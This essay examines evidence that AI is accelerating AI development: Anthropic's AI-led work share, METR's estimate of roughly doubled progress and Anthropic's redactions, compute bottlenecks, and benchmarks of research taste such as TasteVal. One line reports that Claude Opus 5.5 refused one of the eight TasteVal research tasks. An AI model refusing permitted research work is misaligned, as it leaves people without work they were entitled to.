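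### Why two points don't make a forecast

The simplest way to extend the series is with a straight line. If the AI-led share rose from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, it grew by about 4.2 percentage points a month. At that pace, it would take a little over 15 months to grow another 64 points and reach 90%, around the end of 2027.

A straight line would eventually pass 100%. The usual alternative for the spread of a technology is the logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near a ceiling. On this curve the odds, meaning the AI-led share divided by the rest, grow by the same factor every month. The odds were 1 to 99 in February and 26 to 74 in August, a 35-fold increase, or a factor of about 1.8 a month. A share of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, about 26 times the August level. At 1.8 times a month that takes five and a half months, so the curve reaches 90% around February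 2027.

The two dates are ten months apart, and the data give no reason to prefer either, because both curves pass exactly through both points. Many other curves do too. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 50% fits equally well but never reaches 90%. It would describe a lab in which agents soon lead half of the work while people keep control of the rest.

| Date | Straight line | Logistic curve, ceiling 100% | Logistic curve, ceiling 50% |
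|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| August 2026 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| November 2026 | 39% | 67% | 44% |
| February 2027 | 51% | 92% | 49% |
| Reaches 90% | around the end of 2027 | around February 2027 | never |

One more measurement would help a lot. A share near 67% in November 2026 would be strong evidence against the straight line. A share near 40% would rule out the fast curve but leave the other two hard to tell apart, since they still differ by only two points in February 2027.

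The starting figure is also uncertain. Anthropic gives February's share as under 1%, so 1% is the top of the range. Starting from 0.1% makes the straight line reach 90% only about two weeks earlier, but it moves the logistic date to late November 2026, because the odds at 0.1% are about a tenth of the odds at 1%. Grader errors also affect the dates. If the true August share was 19%, the straight line doesn't reach 90% until the summer of 2028, and the logistic curve reaches it in March 2027.

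Even a long and accurate series of figures wouldn't show whether the remaining tasks are like the ones AI already leads. Agents probably took over the easier categories first. If the remaining tasks are mostly ones like choosing between two promising experiments, AI's share could stall well below 90%. It could also jump if a new model is good at a whole group of tasks. Anthropic also expects its figures to change if the labs agree to slow down, and a curve fitted to past data can't account for that.

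Epoch AI hopes that somebody will extrapolate an improved version of its ratings, but warns that this would be tricky. Forecasters would have to know which tasks AI must take over before progress accelerates sharply, and in a simple percentage, a memo counts as much as a breakthrough unless the weights distinguish them. Some tasks may never need automating. Human researchers write memos to share their findings, for instance, but AI systems may have other ways to communicate. AI might even make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, in which case a list of today's human tasks would miss most of what was happening.

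## Checking how much AI speeds up AI development

Claude does 26% of the work, but how much this speeds up AI development depends on how long that work used to take, how much faster it is now, and whether the rest of the work becomes a bottleneck.

### From a share of work to a speed-up

Engineers use Amdahl's law to predict how much faster a computer program will run if they speed up one part of it. If that part used to take a fraction p of the total time and now goes s times faster, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

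S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now goes ten times faster. What used to take 100 hours would then take 76.6, with 2.6 for Claude's part and 74 for the rest. That is an overall speed-up of about 1.3 times. Even if Claude did its part instantly, the other 74 hours would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times. To double the overall speed, work that used to take about 56% of researchers' time would have to go ten times faster with AI.

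Claude could speed up Anthropic's research by more than 1.35 times, because it also helps with most of the other 74% of the work. If the roughly 64% of the work at level 3 went twice as fast and the last 10% didn't change, the 100 hours would shrink to 44.6, a speed-up of 2.2 times. More than half of the hours saved would come from level 3 work, which people still direct closely and which isn't counted in the 26%.

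These calculations treat a share of tasks as a share of time, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how close the two are. The result also depends on whether the share refers to time before or after AI took over the tasks. Suppose AI-led tasks take up 26 of every 100 hours a team works today and would take ten times as long without AI. Doing all the work without AI would then take 74 + 260 = 334 hours, an apparent speed-up of 3.3. If the tasks instead took up 26% of the team's time before AI took over, the same tenfold gain would give a speed-up of 1.3.

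The larger number counts the time each task would have taken without AI, including tasks that people would never have done if they took that long. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. It asked how much more value they were creating with AI, because the time saved can be misleading when AI changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand could take days, but without AI the researcher would probably have made a simple chart instead.

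Experiments also need time to run on processors. If an experiment takes a day to write and three days to run, an agent that writes the code instantly only cuts the total from four days to three. A researcher can start other experiments while one runs, so the number of experiments could grow by much more than a third, but only if the lab has spare processors.

### Why code volume overstates progress

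In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic argued that AI was speeding up AI development. It reported that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, but that by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. In its October securities filing, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

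If the two multiples measure the same thing, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter. But Claude did not become five times better at building its successor that summer. METR, which was inside Anthropic for much of that time, estimates that the company's models are improving at about twice their old rate.

The filing's two figures also look odd together. If Claude wrote 90% of 45 times the old volume, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times what an engineer produced in 2024. It seems unlikely that engineers who now mostly direct agents type more code than they used to. Claude's true share may be well above 90%. The remainder may also include code generated automatically by other software, which Anthropic says was true of its earlier figure.

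A more important reason to distrust line counts is that when code is easy to produce, people often use it for less valuable work. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic lists such clean-up among the work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so Claude didn't save the company four years of an engineer's time.

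Redwood Research argued that even when AI writes 90% of the code, engineers probably become less than twice as productive, because people can now generate a lot of low-value code. A reader objected that a well-run company wouldn't merge bad code. Anthropic's account partly supports this objection, since many of its staff consider Claude's code about as good as human code, though well-written code can still serve a minor purpose.

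Kwa (2026) used the eightfold increase to argue for a larger effect. Assuming that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, Kwa finds that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output under every standard economic model tried. Kwa is a METR researcher but was giving a personal opinion, and some colleagues disagree with it.

Suppose that engineers used to spend half their time coding, and that research output is proportional to the square root of coding multiplied by the square root of everything else. Producing eight times as much code would then multiply research output by √8, or about 2.8, if everything else stays the same.

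The result depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If each piece of code needed a fixed amount of thinking and discussion, engineers who used to code half the time could at most double their output, even with instant coding. A commenter on Kwa's note pointed out that the amount of code would then also at most double, unless some of it was waste. An eightfold increase in code therefore means either that the other work isn't such a strict bottleneck or that much of the code adds little. Kwa's assumption about quality rules out the second explanation, the one Redwood Research would expect.

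Anthropic also surveyed its staff in March 2026. The median of 130 employees on research teams estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, at everything from coding to meetings. He thought this very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates the announcement of Mythos Preview, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of around 1.6.

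Anthropic says the true gain in March was probably somewhat less than fourfold, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down, that later models speed them up, and that its method of measuring this was no longer reliable.

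Another of Anthropic's figures measures how much faster AI can make a program run, though it is easy to mistake for a research speed-up. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a real-world training speed-up, since much depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

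### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, four weeks after Benaich's report. It supports the claim of a speed-up, which had previously lacked outside support. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

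METR got more access than it had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. But Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records and what employees said about them.

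METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, a view held by most but not all of the team. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, which matters because METR doesn't know how well the result applies to open-ended work.

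Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can compare old models, which fail the hard benchmarks, with new ones, which get nearly everything right on the easy ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. METR's main estimate is that this is 1.9 times the earlier rate, so the earlier rate would have been about 15 points a year.

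| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2; the team would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval in the second row is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the construction of the scale. The scale is a particular problem because capability has no natural unit. Someone has to decide how many points a gain from 50% to 60% is worth on an easy benchmark, and how many on a hard one. If the scale gives more points to gains at the hard end, recent progress looks faster. METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most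 fitted the data about equally well.

The earlier rate is uncertain too. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. If the usual rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, the current rate of 29 would be 1.6 times as fast. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

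A single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest class of model, could also explain the data from released models alone, with no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models make this less plausible because they continue the faster trend. Mowshowitz notes that including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. When dprkay redrew METR's graph to allow for both a jump and a change in slope, the slope after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump may therefore account for some of the apparent doubling, but probably not all of it.

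METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times the old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thinks other non-AI factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them.

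Better training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. But labs began releasing these models in late 2024, so METR's earlier period already includes much of their effect. They therefore explain the speedup before October 2025 better than the further speedup afterwards.

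METR's assessment is mainly about AI helping people. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported early signs that this might come soon. The rate of progress could therefore double while people still set the agenda, and a doubling alone wouldn't bring Benaich's prediction much closer to coming true.

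### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. METR also says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers might disagree about the doubling even if they could see it.

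According to Anthropic, the redacted details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the research, but said it is hard to say by how much. The commercial reason for the redactions is plausible, since competitors would value a recipe for faster research. But the redactions leave the public with only part of METR's argument, and that part supports anything from a small acceleration to nearly a tripling.

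Readers also have to trust METR's independence. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

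The exact size of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided the increase is plausibly due to AI. In the public version of a report, Anthropic said in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

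The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

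### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that if AI is doubling the rate of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument starts from two sources of progress, training compute and what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, meaning better algorithms that get more out of the same compute. METR found no increase in the growth rate of training compute, so compute multipliers must account for all of the acceleration.

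Suppose that training compute and algorithms each used to contribute half of the progress. If overall progress has doubled and compute still contributes 0.5 times the old total, algorithms have to contribute the other 1.5, which is three times their old contribution. If algorithms used to provide two thirds of the progress, they have to contribute 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 times to allow for doubts about METR's figures.

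Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and research output grows with the square root of each, tripling output without extra compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for the labour speed-up is therefore about 4 to 9. It rises to perhaps 10 after allowing for the easiest improvements being found first.

A speed-up of 10 would be like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. Cotra distinguishes this from having ten times as many staff, since ten people don't get ten times as much done as one. The number is close to the result of an informal October poll, in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they voted with emoji reactions in Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The model behind the 10 is also rough, so the agreement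 doesn't strongly confirm either number.

### Whether compute limits the speed-up

On 4 December, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, which is below most public estimates. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that McCandlish confirmed that this count includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there notes that, because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest ones, such as Mythos, may have used more. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

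These statements are compatible, because a lab uses compute both for experiments and for training the final model. The final training run may be fairly small, while the experiments that led to the model's design used far more compute in total. Better algorithms can explain most of the gain in capability even if researchers needed a lot of compute to discover them. METR's finding about training compute therefore doesn't settle whether experiments are a bottleneck.

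The best argument that compute is a bottleneck is that an idea can't improve a model until somebody tests it. Agents can propose many changes quickly, but each test takes processor time, and so does running the agents. Chips, power and network connections take much longer to build than software takes to write. In its own essay, Anthropic lists a shortage of them as one way the trend could stall. Anthropic also expects compute to set the pace of AI development if AI ever does all the research.

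Amdahl's law can also describe this limit. Suppose labour takes up 55% of the time needed to make a discovery, waiting for experiments takes up the other 45%, and the lab can't overlap the two. Even infinitely fast researchers would then make discoveries only 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times faster. Greenblatt's model uses the same weights more optimistically. It assumes software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so more labour can always partly make up for a lack of compute. The table compares the two models with compute held fixed.

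| Speed-up of labour | Research speed if experiments are a strict bottleneck | Research speed in Greenblatt's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 times | 2.0 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 2.2 times | 12.6 times |

The two models' predictions hardly differ at first. A lab that doubled its researchers' speed couldn't tell from the results which model applied until it had made much larger gains. A lab could therefore see several years of steady acceleration and still be close to a limit.

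METR's estimate is some evidence against the strict version. If the overall doubling is real and AI caused nearly all of it, algorithms must be improving 2.5 to 3 times faster by Cotra's calculation, which is more than the 2.2 that the strict model allows. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly says that the doubling rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists have endorsed. But if the true acceleration is 1.4, as METR estimates when it includes models from all developers, algorithms need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times faster, which is well within what the strict model allows.

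This evidence also assumes that compute for experiments did not grow unusually fast. Tadepalli (2026) thinks it probably did, arguing in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and compute doubles research speed, and labour accounts for only 55% of that gain. Applying 55% to METR's 80% gives AI a share of 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

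The division is somewhat arbitrary, since Anthropic would have bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. But the growth in compute still matters for judging the bottleneck. If Anthropic needed a lot of extra experiment compute to achieve its doubling, the doubling is little evidence of what faster researchers could do without it. The extra compute would also mean that the labour speed-up is smaller than Cotra thinks. If experiment compute had kept pace with labour, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress would take only three times the labour rather than nine.

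The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that research can reduce the compute it needs. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, the same processors can run twice as many experiments at that standard. Kaplan's figures make this more plausible because they show that a leading lab produced frontier models with less compute than outsiders expected. Agents can also find bugs before a run starts and stop bad runs early. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

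This reply holds only to the extent that small experiments predict what happens in large models. Davidson points out that some algorithms may help only at larger scales. Researchers would then have to keep running compute-heavy tests, however little compute the small ones needed. Davidson still considers it plausible that compute becomes a bottleneck somewhat later, and METR's estimate doesn't rule that out.

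Anthropic could narrow the dispute by publishing how quickly its compute for experiments has grown since 2024. If that compute grew no faster than before while algorithmic progress became two or three times faster, the case for a strict limit would be much weaker.

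## Testing whether AI can choose which research to pursue

If compute for experiments limits how fast a lab can improve its models, the lab can improve them faster by wasting less compute on experiments that teach researchers little. Avoiding such experiments is part of research taste.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes a problem that calls for this skill. A researcher has 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 and about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, and must pick 500 million of the tokens for training a small language model. The score measures how well the model predicts high-quality text, with every language weighted equally. An equal split would give each language about 55.5 million tokens. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the model would then train on the same Zulu text between four and five times.

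Much of the pool is spam, menus and cookie notices. The researcher could next test a filter that removes this junk, or test how many times the Zulu text can be repeated in training before the model stops learning from it. The filter might help with all nine languages, but it would also shrink the Zulu supply and require more repetition. Trying both changes at once would save a run, but the researcher wouldn't know which one helped. A more cautious researcher might first train the same model twice with different random seeds. That wouldn't improve the model, but it would help show how large a difference between runs has to be before it is unlikely to be chance. The newest models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested proposed about 24 experiments in 40 hours, so each poor choice uses up roughly 4% of the budget.

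All of these choices serve a goal that somebody else has set. *TastyBench* (2025), another attempt to measure research taste, calls this tactical taste, or "choosing how to climb the mountain". Research taste also includes choosing the goal, such as deciding whether a model that handles nine languages is worth building, but this is much harder to test.

### Benaich's case for recording failed and rejected ideas

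Benaich argued in an earlier Air Street Press essay, *AI needs science's search history*, that papers omit what models need to learn this judgement. The launch essay calls it "Can AI learn scientific taste". Benaich compares a paper to a browser history with every dead end deleted, and thinks those dead ends are the most likely source of training data for taste.

Benaich's example of a better record comes from Alasdair Russell, who leads a genome-editing group at Cambridge. His group logs its discussions as they happen and turns ideas into nodes in a graph. A node branches when a meeting produces two plausible experiments, and goes dark when someone quietly stops pursuing the idea.

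Even a complete log shows only the results of experiments the lab ran. If a lab considers five experiments and runs one, the results of the other four remain unknown, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A model could learn from such a log to imitate the lab's choices without anyone knowing whether those choices were good. It could also generalize wrongly from the lab's constraints. If a lab has no microscope for cryo-EM, a method of imaging molecules, a model trained on its records might learn that cryo-EM is rarely worth using.

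Benaich therefore wants labs to write down the evidence and their options before each experiment. They would record the expected result, confidence and cost for every option, and explain their choice. Afterwards they would add what happened and how it changed their view. He also suggests that labs sometimes run their second choice too.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) instead uses published papers, training models on their citation data. Citations are plentiful, but they arrive late and don't exist for projects that never became papers.

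Benaich proposes testing whether decision records teach taste by giving one model papers alone and another papers plus records, then having both rank possible experiments on unfamiliar projects. If the records help only in the lab that produced them, they are useful organisational memory. He calls them a promising record but "not yet a training set" until they help elsewhere.

AlphaGo, Benaich's example for AI in science, first learned to imitate moves from human games, which resembles learning from a lab's records. It then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger still without using any human games. This is awkward for Benaich's argument because it shows that human records were unnecessary in Go. Both programs did need a game that ends quickly with a clear winner. A Go program can also easily go back and try a move it rejected, so it has no selective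 labels problem.

Some research can be scored quickly. Benaich describes a robotic chemist in Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times more active than the ones it started with, though people had chosen the goal and the range of ingredients. In most research, results take longer and experts disagree about which projects are promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers compare research proposals, and estimated that the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements held with strong confidence. For the 92 clearest comparisons, it was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of those, give or take about 10 points.

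A closer equivalent of AlphaGo's method is to reward a model for ideas that work when tested. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a system that turned a model's ideas into code and ran it automatically. The model's average idea improved but its best idea didn't, because it settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. This kind of reward can teach a model to choose safe ideas, even though one excellent idea is often worth more in research than a hundred decent ones.

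### How TasteVal compares models with experts

Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, measured tactical taste directly. They built eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences. They keep these tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, and the problem with nine languages is not one of them.

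The model under test acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the numbers. The coding agent is not allowed to suggest experiments or interpret results, so the model under test gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each run ends after 40 hours of processor time.

The 24 human experts directed the same coding agent under the same limits, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and each model made six attempts. The comparison is harder for the models because it uses the experts' best attempt at each task but the average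 of each model's attempts.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculate efficiency by comparing how long two runs took to reach the lower of their two final scores. They count all 40 hours for the weaker run, and only the hours until it first reached that score for the stronger run. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the expert's final score, its efficiency is 40/20 = 2. If the expert reached the model's final score after 10 hours, the model's efficiency is 10/40 = 0.25. They combine the results with a geometric mean, so a model that is twice as efficient on one task and half as efficient on another gets 1.

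If a model beats the expert early, its score doesn't reflect how far ahead it finishes. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore measure the newest models against Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result into a comparison with the expert, using models that they can compare with both.

The table shows some of the results. On the final-score scale, a deliberately weak solution is 0 and the expert's is 1.

| | Efficiency with compute (95% interval) | Final score after the full budget |
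|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the experts. It refused one of the eight tasks, but its efficiency is nearly the same, at 2.25, when the comparison with the experts covers only the other seven.

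The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months. Before that it doubled every 14 months. The final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without accelerating.

The two measures can differ this much because progress gets harder as a run goes on, so a small lead in score late in a run may take many hours to make up. Opus 5.5's two results are consistent if each doubling of compute adds about 12% to the expert's gain over the weak solution. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, which is about 1.2 doublings and would make its gain only 14% larger.

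### What a factor of 2.3 means for a compute budget

At 2.3 times the expert's efficiency, Opus 5.5 reaches the expert's 40-hour result in 17.4 hours (40/2.3) and has 22.6 hours left. The uncertainty in the estimate gives a range of about 9 to 35 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn assume an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, so those 22.6 hours are worth about $57. The saving in labour was much larger in this test, since an expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, and an Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282. Compute savings could matter more at a frontier lab. If a research programme needed $100 million of experiments and the same factor applied, better choices would save about $57 million.

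It may not apply, partly because the test measured time on one processor. A lab that runs experiments on 1,000 processors at once can't assume that a more efficient researcher would need only 435. When experiments run at the same time, a researcher can't use the results of one to choose another, so choosing them well is a somewhat different skill.

Better research taste could still ease the compute bottleneck. If better choices cut the time needed for experiments by a factor of 2.3, the maximum speedup in the strict bottleneck model would rise from 2.2 times to 5.1 times.

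The three-month doubling time is hard to extrapolate. Another year at that pace would multiply efficiency by 16, to about 37, so a model would match the expert's 40-hour result in 65 minutes. Opus 5.5 takes about 1.7 hours per experiment, so such a model would typically match the expert with its first experiment, before it had any results to learn from. With a doubling time of five months, the upper end of the interval, efficiency would reach only about 12.

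### What TasteVal leaves untested

Every TasteVal task came with a goal and a score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and 0.54 understates the model's ability because the experts could see their scores. Still, real research is often more like this version, in which the models had to build their own measure of progress.

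The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied randomly between runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, which makes it prone to the winner's curse, where the best result is overestimated because it was partly lucky.

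More thinking between experiments may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Opus 5.0 write up to 200,000 tokens before it could wait for a result. This version was about 1.4 times as efficient as the normal one, though the uncertainty interval includes no improvement, and its runs cost 53% more. Before an experiment, it often predicted the numerical result and listed the conditions under which it would stop early. Benaich wants human scientists to record similar things.

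None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and 72% of the experts' submissions combined published methods. The absence of new components therefore probably reflects the tasks and the short budget more than a lack of originality specific to the models. Still, TasteVal provides no evidence that AI can find a new research direction.

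Anthropic has tested models on decisions from real research, where the next step was less obvious. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Mythos Preview would win half of all comparisons only if more than two thirds of a researcher's decisions were poor.

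This test also has a selective labels problem. The judge knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had carried out the model's suggestion.

### What happened when researchers ran AI's ideas

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader kind of choice by giving models only the literature up to the end of 2025 and asking for research proposals. It compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that researchers published in the same fields between January and August 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched each other. The models often identified the same problems as the researchers but seldom proposed the same concrete approaches.

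Similarity to human work is a doubtful measure of taste, since a brilliant idea that nobody else had thought of would score zero, even if it led to an AlphaGo-like shift. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were mostly weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. But the models tested included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody ran the proposed experiments.

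Reviewers can rate a research idea differently once it has been carried out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without revealing the source, and they spent an average of 103 hours on their projects. Before the work, reviewers gave the AI ideas an overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0.

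After execution, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, but with only 43 projects the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Scores before and after execution were only weakly related, which casts doubt on expert reviews in general and weakens the evidence from the blind review of the *IdeaTaste* proposals. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

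In the 2026 experiments with automatically executed ideas, Si and colleagues used Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5. One task was to improve a method for training a small model to solve maths problems. The best AI solution raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, against 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course. The 0.6-point lead could easily be luck, because the search picked the best of hundreds of ideas by their validation scores. On the other task, the AI cut the training time of a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. That record came from a public leaderboard on which people had built on each other's work, so the two sides didn't have equal time.

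Agents did far better in a study of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let Claude agents propose and run their own experiments on this problem. A method's score is the share it closes of the gap between the weak model's performance (0%) and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers (100%). According to Anthropic, two researchers reached 23% in seven days. The agents reached 97% after five further days, at a cost of about $18,000.

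The agents had more working time, since 800 hours in five days is equivalent to nearly seven agents working around the clock. Their result also didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models. But they designed every experiment themselves and won by a wide margin. People had chosen the problem and defined the score, which gave the agents some of the advantages AlphaGo had in Go.

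## How to judge whether an autonomous AI team has beaten human researchers

Anthropic reported the agents' win on weak-to-strong supervision in April 2026, six months before Benaich predicted that an autonomous AI team would beat human-led model research. He presumably has something harder in mind, but his one-sentence prediction has no criteria for deciding whether it has come true.

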